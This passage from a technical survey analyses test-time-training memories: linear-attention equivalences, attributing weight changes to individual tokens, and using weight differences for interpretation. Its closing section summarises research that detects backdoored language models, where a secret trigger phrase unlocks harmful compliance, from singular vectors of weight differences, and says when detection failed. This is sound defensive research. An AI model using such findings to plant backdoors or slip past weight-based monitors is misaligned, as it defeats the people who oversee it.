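The derivation above covers a single layer. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, extend it to memories with several layers, provided that the last is linear and has no bias. Such a memory has the form $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for everything before the last matrix. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns one gradient step on a key $k$ that updates all the layers. A read after that step gives

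$$o = \big(W_t + e_t\,\phi_t(k)^\top\big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q), \qquad e_t = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_t(k)}$$

where $\phi_t$ is the earlier part of the memory before the step and $\phi_{t+1}$ the same part after it. The proof is the chain rule. Theorem 5.2 repeats the step for a whole sequence:

$$o_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t} e_i\,\phi_i(k_i)^\top\Big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$$

Theorem 5.3 adds momentum, which changes only how strongly each token counts. If $\beta_s$ is the momentum coefficient at step $s$, token $i$'s error signal gains the factor

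$$\sum_{j=i}^{t}\ \prod_{s=i+1}^{j}\beta_s$$

where an empty product counts as one. At a constant momentum of 0.9, the factor is 1 for the newest token, 1.9 for the one before it and close to the full tenfold contribution for old ones.

Liu and colleagues expect their theorems to hold for Titans, but Theorem 5.3 has no term for forgetting. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) supplies the missing coefficient. Its update keeps a fraction $\gamma_t$ of the weights at each step. In a chunk of $C$ tokens, with all gradients taken at the weights from the chunk's start, token $t$'s gradient reaches the end with weight

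$$c_t = \eta_t \sum_{j=t}^{C}\Big(\prod_{i=t+1}^{j}\beta_i\Big)\Big(\prod_{i=j+1}^{C}\gamma_i\Big)$$

Each term in the sum describes the part of the gradient that enters the weights at step $j$. This part shrinks in the momentum buffer between steps $t$ and $j$, then decays in the weights until the end of the chunk.

Oddly, the coefficient is largest for a token well before the last one. With $\beta = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 1, it is 1 for the last token, peaks at 7.8 for the token 24 places before the end, and falls to 4.0 at 100 places before the end. In the paper's comparison of its formula with a step-by-step run over 65,536 tokens, the final network weights differed by less than two parts in a million.

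These coefficients also affect what the model can do. When the researchers trained a version that averaged momentum and decay over each chunk, its score on finding a hidden passkey in 8,000 tokens fell from 95.4% to 6.8%. A write log for such a model needs every token's coefficients rather than chunk averages.

### Two writes in two dimensions

Suppose that a memory made of one matrix starts at zero and writes two pairs from a lease within the same chunk. A token in the rent clause gives $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_1 = (2, 0)$. A token in the notice clause gives $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. With the squared error and a step size of ½, the effective values equal the values, and

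$$\Delta W = v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

A read with the rent key returns $(2, 0.6)$ instead of $(2, 0)$ because the keys overlap by 0.6, which adds 0.6 of the notice value to the answer. With the log, we can attribute all of the 2 to the rent clause and all of the 0.6 to the notice clause.

Now suppose the log is gone. The standard way to break up a matrix is the singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of outer products between perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions, each with a strength. The strengths here are about 2.10 and 0.76. The stronger input direction, $(0.99, 0.13)$, is close to the rent key. The weaker one, $(-0.13, 0.99)$, has a cosine of only 0.72 with the notice key, an error of 44 degrees. The decomposition could not have found both keys, because it always returns perpendicular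 directions and these keys are not perpendicular. Singular directions can be worth studying for other reasons, but they do not identify the individual writes.

No cleverer decomposition would solve the problem. Irie and colleagues warn that the attention form of a layer is not unique, and in this example it is easy to find a rival. A memory that stored $(2, 0.6)$ under the key $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$ under the key $(0, 1)$ would have exactly the same weights. In general, let the columns of $E$ be the effective values and the columns of $H$ the effective keys. Then for any invertible matrix $R$,

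$$\Delta W = E H^\top = (E R)\,(H R^{-\top})^\top$$

and every choice of $R$ gives another list of writes. All these lists produce the same output for every query, so no experiment on the finished memory can pick out the true one. The order of the writes is lost as well, since a sum is the same in any order. What makes one list correct is what happened during the run, and only a record of the run contains that.

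If there are few tokens, a log of the keys can be enough without the values. From the two keys here, one could solve $\Delta W = E H^\top$ for $E$ and recover $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. This works as long as no key is a linear combination of the others, which requires the keys to have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

### When earlier layers change too

In a deeper memory, Liu and colleagues' sum covers only the last matrix. The earlier layers also change as the memory reads, and the theorems include those changes in $\phi$. The log holds $\phi_i(k_i)$, computed when the memory wrote token $i$, but a later query passes through a newer $\phi$. Even a query identical to the old key no longer produces the logged vector.

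Comparing a read before the document with a read after it makes the gap visible:

$$f_T(q) - f_0(q) = \Delta W\,\phi_T(q) + W_0\,\big(\phi_T(q) - \phi_0(q)\big)$$

The term with $\Delta W$ splits over tokens, but the theorems do not split the other term, which arises because the original last matrix receives different features. The name "linear attention" is therefore slightly inaccurate for a memory whose earlier layers also learn.

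The weights of the earlier layers do split. Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTTT*, write the change in every layer of their memory as the same kind of decaying sum,

$$\Delta W^{(l)}_t = \alpha_t\,\Delta W^{(l)}_{t-1} - \eta^{(l)}_t\,\delta_t^{(l)}\,h_t^{(l-1)\top}$$

where $\delta_t^{(l)}$ is the error signal that reaches layer $l$, $h_t^{(l-1)}$ is the vector that enters the layer, and $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the change that the layer keeps. Their design decays only the change and leaves the initial state alone, so subtracting the initial state gives the surviving writes with no further correction. Among multi-layer memories this makes it an unusually convenient one to study.

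An exact split of the weight change still doesn't give an exact split of the output. Suppose a hidden unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and its input for some query is $-1$. Two tokens each write a change that raises this input by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the output at zero, but together they raise it to 0.2, so there is no fact about which token produced the 0.2.

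Experimenters who train their own model can avoid this by updating only the last matrix, which slightly improved results in Liu and colleagues' tests. The function $\phi$ is then fixed, so a read is a weighted sum over past writes.

### Gradients from the start of the chunk

Taking all of a chunk's gradients at its starting weights only approximates learning one token at a time, and the approximation gets coarser as the chunk gets longer. The update is still a sum of outer products, so it can still be split by token, but each token's share now reflects its gradient at the chunk's starting weights rather than at the weights left by the previous token.

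In the lease example both tokens were in one chunk, so neither affected the other's error signal. Put them in separate chunks instead. By the time the notice token arrives, the memory already returns $(1.2, 0)$ for its key. The write has to correct that, so its effective value is $(-1.2, 1)$ and not $(0, 1)$, and the result is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.28 & -0.96 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

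A read with the notice key now returns exactly $(0, 1)$. In the log, the rent token's share is still $v_1 k_1^\top$. Subtracting it leaves a top row of $(-0.72, -0.96)$, which is a correction for the share just subtracted. A memory that had never processed the rent clause would have zeros in that row.

When tokens share a chunk, subtracting one token's write gives what the memory would hold without that token, as long as the other tokens' keys and values stay the same. Large chunks therefore make this easier to work out. A dot-product loss has a similar advantage, because the error signal at the last matrix is just the value times the step size, with no correction.

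The drawback is that repeated writes add up. Suppose a lease states the rent three times with the same key and value. If all three statements fall in one chunk, each is written at full strength, and a read returns three times the value. With an update after every token, as in the squared-error example, the first statement stores the value and leaves no error for the other two to correct, so their shares are zero. A sentence's contribution can therefore depend on where the chunk boundaries fall.

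Loo and colleagues reduce the approximation error by repeatedly refining an estimate of the error signals for the whole sequence. Their models normally make two refinements on a prompt, but take exact steps when generating text. A log of such a model should hold the error signals that the run used, because recomputing them later with exact steps would give somewhat different writes, particularly on long documents.

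### Rescaled rows

Liu and colleagues point out that the row rescaling used by Zhang and colleagues stops the state from being a simple sum over the history, which prevents the model from computing it in parallel. The problem is smaller when analysing a finished run, because the scaling factors are already known.

Rescaling the rows amounts to multiplying the matrix from the left by a diagonal matrix. If $D_c$ holds the factors for chunk $c$ and $G_c$ is the sum of that chunk's outer products, the weights after $N$ chunks are

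$$W^{(N)} = D_N \cdots D_1 W_0 + \sum_{c=1}^{N} D_N \cdots D_c\, G_c$$

Unrolling the update restores the sum over tokens. Each token keeps its effective key, while the logged factors shrink or stretch the coordinates of its effective value.

However, the shares are no longer independent. In the lease example, rescaling the rows to length one turns the top row from $(2, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, so the rent token's effective value becomes $(1, 0)$. If a third token in the chunk writes $(2, 0)$ under the key $(0, 1)$, which is at right angles to the rent key, the top row before rescaling is $(2, 2)$. After rescaling, the rent token's effective value is only $(0.71, 0)$, although its own key and value have not changed.

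### What Muon does to a token's share

Muon makes tokens depend on each other more strongly. For a summed gradient with singular value decomposition $G = USV^\top$, it returns approximately $UV^\top$, with every strength set to one. Liu and colleagues write the result for LaCT (the large-chunk design of Zhang and colleagues) as a sum in which Muon acts on each token's outer product separately. That cannot be right in general, because Muon of a sum is not the sum of the Muons. In the lease example, treating the two writes separately gives the left-hand matrix below, and the actual operation gives the right-hand one:

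$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & -0.21 \\ 0.21 & 0.98 \end{pmatrix}$$

The error doesn't affect Theorems 5.1 to 5.3, which leave Muon out.

A correct split does exist. What follows is an original derivation, not a result from any of these papers. Since $GG^\top = US^2U^\top$,

$$UV^\top = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}\, G = P\,G$$

where the inverse covers only the directions that $G$ uses. Orthogonalising the gradient is therefore the same as multiplying it from the left by a matrix $P$. Because $G$ is a sum over the chunk's tokens,

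$$UV^\top = \sum_{t} (P e_t)\, h_t^\top$$

Every token has a share, and the shares add up exactly to the whole. The same argument applies to the approximation that Muon uses in practice, because each iteration also multiplies the current matrix from the left by a matrix computed from that current matrix.

But $P$ depends on every token in the chunk and, if the model uses momentum, on earlier chunks. In the example, it multiplies the strong output direction by 0.48 and the weak one by 1.31. This changes the rent token's effective value from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.13, -0.52)$. The token's original value was zero in the second coordinate, but its share now has a sizeable negative entry there, which offsets part of the notice token's share. If the rent token had been alone in its chunk, its effective value would have become $(1, 0)$.

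There is also more than one way to do the split. The identity $UV^\top = G\,(G^\top G)^{-1/2}$ holds just as well, and it leaves the effective values alone while changing the keys. For the example, the two versions give the rent token these shares:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.13 & 0 \\ -0.52 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & -0.21 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both versions split the same update exactly, so a study that reports token shares under Muon should specify which one it used. Multiplying from the left seems the better default because it leaves the key unchanged, as momentum, decay and row rescaling do. The match between a query and a logged key then has the same meaning under all four operations. In TTT-NTP, which solves one regression for the whole prompt, the inverse matrix multiplies from the right, so it mixes the keys.

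Combining the pieces for LaCT's last matrix without momentum, a token in chunk $c$ ends up with the share

$$(D_N \cdots D_c\,P_c\,e_t)\,h_t^\top$$

The log contains everything needed to compute it. It measures how much of the matrix came from this token, given all the others. It does not show what the matrix would be without the token, because removing the token would change $P_c$ and the scaling factors.

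### More tokens than dimensions

A layer with $d$ input dimensions can hold at most $d$ perpendicular keys. Sun and colleagues use chunks of 16 tokens and heads 64 dimensions wide, well within this limit. Large-chunk models exceed it. In a language model of width 1,536 with the fast-weight size that Zhang and colleagues use, each layer's memory is the size of four heads, each with three 384-by-384 matrices. A chunk of 4,096 tokens then has about eleven tokens for every input dimension of a head.

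One consequence is more leakage. For random keys of length one and unrelated values of equal length, the leak into a read from the $C-1$ other writes in a chunk is typically $\sqrt{(C-1)/d}$ times as long as the stored value. That ratio is about 0.5 for 16 tokens in 64 dimensions and 3.3 for 4,096 tokens in 384 dimensions. Trained keys are not random, and a model can give unimportant tokens tiny step sizes, so the real ratio could be much lower. Still, the calculation suggests that such a memory can't return thousands of separate values cleanly.

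The weight difference also reveals less about the keys as the number of independent keys approaches the dimension. With 16 independent keys and 16 independent effective values in 64 dimensions, the difference matrix gives a nonzero output only for queries with a component in the 16-dimensional space the keys span. An experimenter without a log could find that space and rule out any candidate key outside it. They would lack only the 16-by-16 matrix that combines 16 known directions into the original keys. Once a chunk has 384 independent keys in 384 dimensions, the keys span the whole space, so this test can't rule out any candidate.

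Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. In one such matrix, the effective keys and values of 4,096 tokens contain 3.1 million numbers, while the weight difference contains 147,456, about 21 times fewer. No method can recover the full list of writes from that difference without assumptions about what the writes look like. Saving only the keys is no longer enough either, because the values alone contain more unknowns than the weight difference provides equations.

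Muon adds a further limit. When a chunk's gradient uses all 384 dimensions, the orthogonalised update has 384 strengths of about one, whatever the text. Another token can't make the update larger and can only change each token's share of it. $P$ amplifies the weak directions, so the tokens that gain the most are those whose effective values point in directions few others use. An unusual clause or noise could therefore change the weights more than its step size suggests.

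### With and without the log

For a memory whose last matrix is the only one that changes, the log and the snapshots answer different questions.

| Question | With a write log | With two snapshots only |
|---|---|---|
| What does the memory return for a query? | yes | yes |
| How much did each token add to that answer? | yes | no |
| In what order did the writes happen? | yes | no |
| Did the memory write under a particular key? | yes | at most it can rule a key out, and only with fewer tokens than dimensions |
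| What would the memory hold without one token? | yes for plain sums within a chunk, otherwise only by rerunning | no |

If the log is lost, anyone with the document and the model can recover the writes by running the model on the document again, with the same chunk boundaries and numerical settings, and recording them. This isn't possible with only a saved memory, such as one left over from another user's session, so the analysis has to rely on the matrix alone.

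## Whether the change holds stored content

An exact split shows which tokens changed the memory and by how much, but not that anyone can recover a fact from the result. Most descriptions of these memories assume that stored facts can be recovered. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026), for example, describes the inner loop as compressing an ever-growing store of keys and values into a fixed-size network that preserves the critical associations.

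Liu and colleagues dispute this account, but more strongly in some places than in others. On their project page, they write that test-time training "is not test-time memorization". In their lay summary for ICML, which published the paper, they call the picture of a temporary memory "incomplete". If the stronger claim is true, a weight difference may contain no stored content. If only the milder one is true, some ways of looking for that content will fail and others may work.

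### Four results that a store should not produce

Liu and colleagues worked with a 760-million-parameter LaCT language model, a smaller LaCT model that renders a new view of a scene from two photographs, and ViTTT, an image classifier with fast weights. They reasoned that if the inner loop stores key-value pairs for later retrieval, the model should perform better the more closely the loop fits those pairs.

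Trained language and view-synthesis models were run with more gradient steps per write, without retraining, to get a closer fit. The extra steps lowered the inner loss, as expected, but performance on both tasks got steadily worse.

To worsen the memory's fit, researchers reversed the sign of every fast-weight gradient, so that each write raised the memory's loss instead of lowering it. They trained these models from scratch with the reversed update, which let the slow weights adapt to it. The models performed about as well as the originals.

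Their other two results concern retrieval. A query should resemble the key it is meant to match, so they compared queries and keys in the view-synthesis model using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors on a plane and keeps neighbours together where possible. Across layers, the queries fell in clearly different regions from the keys, and the memory's outputs fell in clearly different regions from the values. They then read the memory with each token's key instead of its query, which also made little difference.

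| Model | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis, image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Liu and colleagues do not say in their paper or ICML poster whether they retrained the models that read with keys. If they did, the result means that a model can learn to work without a separate query projection. If they instead replaced queries with keys in an already trained model, it means that the vectors used for reading hardly affect the output, which would be much stronger evidence against retrieval. Retraining seems more likely, because perplexity fell, and feeding a trained network vectors from a different distribution would normally raise it.

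### Reversing the sign keeps the information

Gradient ascent sounds like the most damaging of these results, since a memory that moves away from its targets should not remember them. But all three models use the dot-product loss, $-f_W(k)^\top v$, and its gradient is proportional to $v$:

$$\nabla_W\big(-f_W(k)^\top(-v)\big) = -\,\nabla_W\big(-f_W(k)^\top v\big)$$

Ascent with the value $v$ is therefore the same update as descent with the value $-v$. Momentum and Muon preserve this equivalence, because negating the input to either one negates its output. The value comes from a learned projection, $v = \theta_V x$, so a model trained with ascent can do exactly what the original does by learning $-\theta_V$ in place of $\theta_V$. Liu and colleagues give essentially the same explanation, writing that the learned attention operator absorbs the sign.

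The lease example shows why the information survives. The memory that wrote the rent clause and the notice clause in one chunk ended with

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and gradient ascent would have left $-\Delta W$. The dot-product loss, added up over the two pairs, is $-5$ for the first matrix and $+5$ for the second. By that measure the second memory has failed completely. Yet a later layer needs only to multiply its output by $-1$ to get everything back, and a different rent would change both matrices by the same amount.

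The equivalence also gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary by chance, although Liu and colleagues don't use it that way. Random starting values for $\theta_V$ are normally as likely to be negative as positive, so if the value projection is linear, training with ascent is the same procedure as training with descent from a different random start. The gap between 16.43 and 16.19 would then be a difference that can occur between two runs of the same model. A single pair of runs gives only a crude estimate, but it is a reason to be cautious about any perplexity difference of a quarter of a point.

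The view-synthesis score counts in favour of storage. If attention in that model stays within a single image, as it does in Cai and colleagues' image models, then information from the input photographs can reach the new view only through the fast weights. The memory trained with ascent scored 25.85 decibels, close to the original's score, so it would have passed on nearly as much of that information.

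A squared-error memory has no such symmetry. In the earlier lease example, the rent appears three times and the memory updates after each one. Descent stores $v$ on the first update and then stops, but ascent gives $-v$, then $-3v$, then $-7v$, because each update enlarges the error and so makes the next update larger. Negating the value projection can't undo that growth.

Liu and colleagues did not test the original TTT layers or Titans, both of which use squared error, so for now the ascent result applies only to dot-product memories. They put off testing Titans until an implementation is available.

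### Inner loss and matching queries

The finding about extra gradient steps also depends on the loss. A dot-product loss has no minimum at the target. With a single-matrix memory, a key and value of length one, and a step size of one, a read returns $v$ after one step, $2v$ after two and $3v$ after three. The loss falls from $-1$ to $-2$ to $-3$ while the output moves further from the target $v$. LaCT rescales its weights after each update, which prevents unlimited growth, but extra steps can then displace more of the initial state.

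The outer loop also trained the slow weights to use the output of a memory that takes a fixed number of steps, so changing that number at inference gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Liu and colleagues offer this mismatch as an explanation. It would harm a model equally whether or not its memory stores facts.

The t-SNE plots are weak evidence about retrieval because queries and keys can occupy different regions and still match as well as if they overlapped. Suppose every query were a key plus one fixed vector at right angles to all the keys. A plot could show two separate clouds, but the dot product of a query with any stored key would be the same as without the added vector. In a single-matrix memory, each write would therefore contribute the same amount to each read. The plots also show $q$ and $k$, while LaCT matches the hidden vectors $\phi(q)$ and $\phi(k)$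 inside the memory, so a write log would be needed to give the actual matches.

Reading with keys makes more sense in the LaCT language model than in ordinary attention. Liu and colleagues expected it to be disruptive because in ordinary attention a token's key mostly matches the token itself. The LaCT model reads before it writes, so a token's key can match only earlier tokens with similar keys. In a lease, for example, the key for a second mention of the rent would match the first mention, which is sensible to retrieve.

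None of the three tasks requires a model to return a particular fact. The perplexity scores come from books, where the attention window contains most of the information needed for prediction, so changing how the memory works may not affect them much.

### What remains after the objections

The experiments show that an experimenter can't pass a logged key through the network and assume that the output will resemble the logged value. The value may come back with the opposite sign, mixed with other values, or in a form that only the later layers can use. The experiments also show that a falling inner loss doesn't mean the memory has stored a fact.

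But the results don't show that the context is absent from the weights. The linear-attention formula that Liu and colleagues prove still contains one outer product for every token. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) describes such a sum as a memory from which a query retrieves a superposition of stored values. For plain additive updates, "linear attention" and "key-value memory" are two names for the same computation. This equivalence doesn't show how well the computation works as a memory. *Double-Take* (2026) treats LaCT as a memory and examines whether it can write many associations in one large update without interference and connect information from different positions.

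Asking a model for a fact is a more direct test. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, tested a public 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet. Liu and colleagues describe DeltaNet as equivalent to a TTT layer with a single matrix and squared error. In its plain form, it has no attention layers that could keep a separate copy of the text. The model scored 80.4% on RULER tests that hide one item in 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, which would be very unlikely unless its matrices held the item in some usable form. The public LaCT model scored 85.2%, but its attention window could have supplied some of those answers.

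Usable recall also depends on what the outer loop trained the slow weights to do. Kim and Kothari trained both models further on descriptions of events in simulated worlds, and asked about a fact only after at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 more changes to the world. This training changed the slow weights but not the memory's update rule.

On BABILong, which scatters the facts needed for an answer through long distracting text, LaCT scored 21.5% before this training, 31.1% after it, and 25.6% after the same training without the questions. Kim and Kothari trained only one model per condition, and they don't claim that the delay itself caused the gain, since any practice at answering questions might have helped. But a memory that fails to return a fact under one set of slow weights might return it under another, so poor recall is weak evidence about what the update rule can store.

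A small test of Titans suggests the same thing, though it is hard to interpret. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave a Titans model of width 128 sets of 10, 25 and 50 facts. They report 100% memorisation, but the model scored only 0% to 40% on free completion, depending on the number of facts, and 45% to 85% on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that Titans stores facts but fails to retrieve them because of interference.

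However, they measure memorisation by whether the training loss converged, and Liu and colleagues give good reason to distrust a fitting loss as evidence of storage. The multiple-choice scores are more informative, because a model can sometimes select a correct answer it can't generate, but how far 45% is above chance depends on the number of options.

The test is also very small, and Zahn and Chana use Titans as a baseline for their own method, which keeps facts in an external database and scored 100%. They attribute Titans to "De et al., 2024" instead of Behrouz and colleagues, which adds to the doubt about which implementation they ran. A mismatch between queries and keys could explain the gap just as well as interference. In the Decision Titan experiments, recall was perfect with a matching identifier and poor without one.

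### A memory divided into slots

In a dense memory, every token can contribute to every entry of the weight difference. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) instead uses a large table in which each token reads and writes only a few rows. This memory, FwPKM, has 262,144 slots, each with a value vector of 512 numbers.

To find a slot, the model splits a token's query in two and compares each half with its own list of 512 half-keys. Each pairing of a half-key from one list with a half-key from the other is the address of one slot, which gives $512^2$ addresses. The model picks the eight best-matching slots and returns a weighted average of their values. This average is the prediction $\hat v_t$, and the target is the value vector of the *next* token, $v_{t+1}$. After each chunk, slot $i$ changes by

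$$\Delta V_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t} g_t\, s_{t,i}\,(v_{t+1} - \hat v_t)$$

where the sum covers the $N_i$ tokens that read the slot, $s_{t,i}$ is the slot's weight in token $t$'s average, and $g_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate also controls how much the model uses the memory's output. In the lease, the slots that "rent is" reads would move towards the value vector for "900".

Zhao and Jones tested recall with 500 passages, each containing five short identifiers with six-digit codes. They put the memory into 12-layer models with about 112 million ordinary parameters. When the other layers had no unrestricted attention, accuracy was often below 10% after one reading. In many cases it rose above 50% after a second reading, and above 70% after further readings. Models trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens could retrieve codes from sequences of 128,000.

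Rereading adds gradient steps to a finished model, as Liu and colleagues did with LaCT, but here the extra steps help. The task and the loss are also different. Squared error is smallest when the prediction matches the target, and one write may cover only part of the distance. If eight slots have equal weight, the gate is fully open and no other token uses them, one pass closes an eighth of the gap between the prediction and the target, and four passes close 41%. (These figures are calculated from the update rule and ignore changes to the half-keys.) Whether better fitting improves recall therefore seems to depend on the design.

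Two further checks concern whether the models use what they write to memory. When Zhao and Jones froze the fast weights, predictions on long documents became significantly worse, while those on shorter educational texts changed less. But in models with unrestricted attention, the gates stayed close to zero. The gate also scales the writes, so the memory in these models barely changes, and comparing its weights before and after use would be a poor way to look for stored content. Limiting attention to 512 tokens for most of training made the models use the memory more.

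### Where the slot labels come from

Zhao and Jones also traced, slot by slot, how a model that had read a 4,000-token passage four times gave the code 964876 for the identifier 8320. They listed the eight slots that each of two memory layers read for every digit. For each slot, they showed the token that addressed it at the latest write, the token whose value it received, and a snippet of the surrounding text. Most slots carried the correct next digit from the correct sentence. Others carried digits from other codes or unrelated words from the passage, and one was marked "(Empty)".

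Zhao and Jones say that they "decode" the slots, but they give no procedure for turning a slot's 512 numbers into a token. The labels almost certainly come from a separate record of which token last wrote to each slot. A single vector is very unlikely to yield a verbatim snippet of the text, and "(Empty)" is a natural label for a slot with no recorded writer. The trace therefore shows where a slot's content came from, but not that the numbers in the slot encode the digit 9.

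The distinction matters because slots are shared. In 32,000-token stretches of long documents, Zhao and Jones found that about 85% of accesses went to a slot that was accessed more than once, and that slots in use averaged about 3.5 accesses. The update averages the writes to a shared slot, so the slot's value can be a blend even when its label names a single token.

A fuller log would list every token that wrote to a slot, with its weight and its error signal. The list would usually be short, which is the main advantage over a dense memory, where thousands of tokens can contribute to each entry.

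Two snapshots without a log are also more informative here than for a dense memory. A single pass over 4,096 tokens can change at most 32,768 slots, an eighth of the table, and all remaining rows of the difference are exactly zero. If only one token wrote to a slot, the slot's change points from the old prediction towards that token's target, so an experimenter could compare that change with the value vectors of candidate tokens. Zhao and Jones do not report trying this. The snapshots would need to include the half-keys, which also change during reading and can send the same query to different slots later.

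The gate gives a quick indication of what the model writes most strongly, and logging it takes little compute because it is one number per token. In a single illustrative example, a Wikipedia article about the company Sakana AI, the gate in layer 10 opened mainly for unfamiliar names, such as those of the company's founders, while the gate in layer 2 stayed open for nearly everything.

FwPKM uses the same fast weights for every sequence in a batch, whereas LaCT keeps a separate set for each. Unless documents go through FwPKM one at a time, their writes end up in the same weight difference.

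### Designs that make the difference easier to read

Liu and colleagues also simplified their models step by step until only ordinary linear attention was left, to show that much of the machinery was unnecessary. The same experiments show what would be lost by building a memory that is easier to analyse. Each row below includes all the changes in the rows above it, and a dash means the change did not apply to that model.

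| Design | Language model, perplexity | View synthesis, decibels | Classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Remove weight rescaling | 16.31 | 25.93 | – |
| Replace the MLP with one matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| Remove per-token step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 | – |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | – | – |
| Remove Muon | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% (gradient normalisation removed instead) |

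The paper gives two figures for how much the full reduction raises the language model's perplexity. The introduction reports an advantage of 0.87 for the "full TTT model", while the results section reports a loss of about 0.4. Both subtractions are correct, but they use different baselines. The 0.87 is measured from the version that updates only the last layer, which scored 15.93 and is already a simplification. The 0.4 is measured from the original, which scored 16.43. The two figures for view synthesis, 0.24 and 0.2 decibels, differ for the same reason.

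Updating only the last layer is the most useful change for interpretation, and it gave the best results on all three tasks in these experiments, although the gains in image quality and accuracy were small. The memory layer also ran about two and a half times as fast.

Fixing the earlier layers keeps logged keys comparable with later queries and also makes weight differences from different documents easier to compare. In an ordinary LaCT memory, each document changes the earlier layers differently, so the same column in two last-layer differences can respond to different input features. If those layers are fixed, the column always responds to the same feature, so averaging or subtracting the differences makes more sense. The snapshots also shrink to a third of their size, because LaCT's three matrices have the same number of weights and only one still changes.

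If the rescaling is removed, the experimenter doesn't need to log scaling factors. Perplexity rose by 0.38 at that step, but later variants without rescaling returned to 15.97, so the removal probably does no lasting harm. Replacing the MLP with a single matrix removes the hidden layer, so the effective keys are the projected tokens. This change reduced view synthesis quality by 0.22 decibels and had no visible effect on the language model.

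Removing Muon raised perplexity by 0.83, more than three times the gap between the ascent and descent runs. But Muon also makes each token's share of the weight change depend on the rest of its chunk, so removing it makes the change easier to analyze but makes the model worse. In-Place TTT avoids this problem because its updates are plain sums.

FwPKM's changes are more local than those of any of these dense variants, but it is also larger and slower. A model with two such memories and one fixed table of the same size had 516 million parameters, compared with 112 million without them, and processed about 21 training samples per second instead of 54. Zhao and Jones attribute much of the slowdown to software that is not yet optimised for sparse updates. The table also retains content less well than its size might suggest. When they fed a model 4 million tokens from each of six specialist fields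 in turn, its predictions improved in the current field, but the gain was often lost after it processed later fields.

The simpler version has to be trained with these changes in place, because the slow weights of a finished LaCT model were trained to work with the original memory. Training the 760-million-parameter language model took Liu and colleagues about 56 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

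## Reading directions in the weight change and treating it as a task vector

Without a write log, we can't recover the individual writes from two snapshots of a memory, but the difference between the snapshots still has structure. Researchers who study fine-tuned models use this kind of structure by examining the strongest directions in a weight difference or by adding the whole difference to other weights. Applying either method to a memory network is still a proposal.

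### Input and output directions

In the singular value decomposition of a weight difference,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

the right singular vectors $v_i$ lie in the same space as the effective keys, the left singular vectors $u_i$ lie in the same space as the effective values, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the strengths. If the vector entering the layer has length one and points along $v_i$, the writes change the layer's output by $\sigma_i u_i$. So $v_i$ describes which queries the change affects, and $u_i$ describes what they get back. Flipping the signs of both vectors leaves their product the same, so an interpretation has to cover both ends of a direction.

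The experimenter can interpret a right singular vector $v_i$, a list of 384 numbers, only by comparing it with something known, and keys are the natural choice. Keys depend on context, so the experimenter would run phrases such as "the rent is" through the model, record the effective keys, and measure their cosine similarity with $v_i$.

An experimenter can compare left singular vectors with effective values, and in some designs with token embeddings. The targets in In-Place TTT are learned mixtures of token embeddings, so an experimenter could pass a candidate token's embedding through the same learned projection and compare the result with $u_i$. A separate memory's output passes through further slow weights before it joins the model's main activations, so its left singular vectors don't share a coordinate system with the embeddings and can't be meaningfully compared with them directly.

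### Monitoring fine-tuned models

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models without using the training data. These behaviours include backdoors, where a secret phrase makes a model comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for two matrices in every layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection. They then decomposed each difference and kept the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values.

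They then ran ordinary chat transcripts through the model and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each vector. They counted a later input as suspicious if its similarity to any vector fell outside the range recorded for that vector.

In eight of nine backdoor settings, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to prompts containing the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the responses to trigger prompts. The paper's introduction gives 93% to 100% for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the ninth model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the calibration transcripts, and a rerun with other trigger words worked much better. On three models trained to forget a topic, the method detected 36% to 95% of responses about that topic.

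In one backdoored model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked only twelfth by singular value in its matrix, so checking only the strongest few directions would have missed it. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model, detection ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others, which is why knowing a memory's initial state is valuable.

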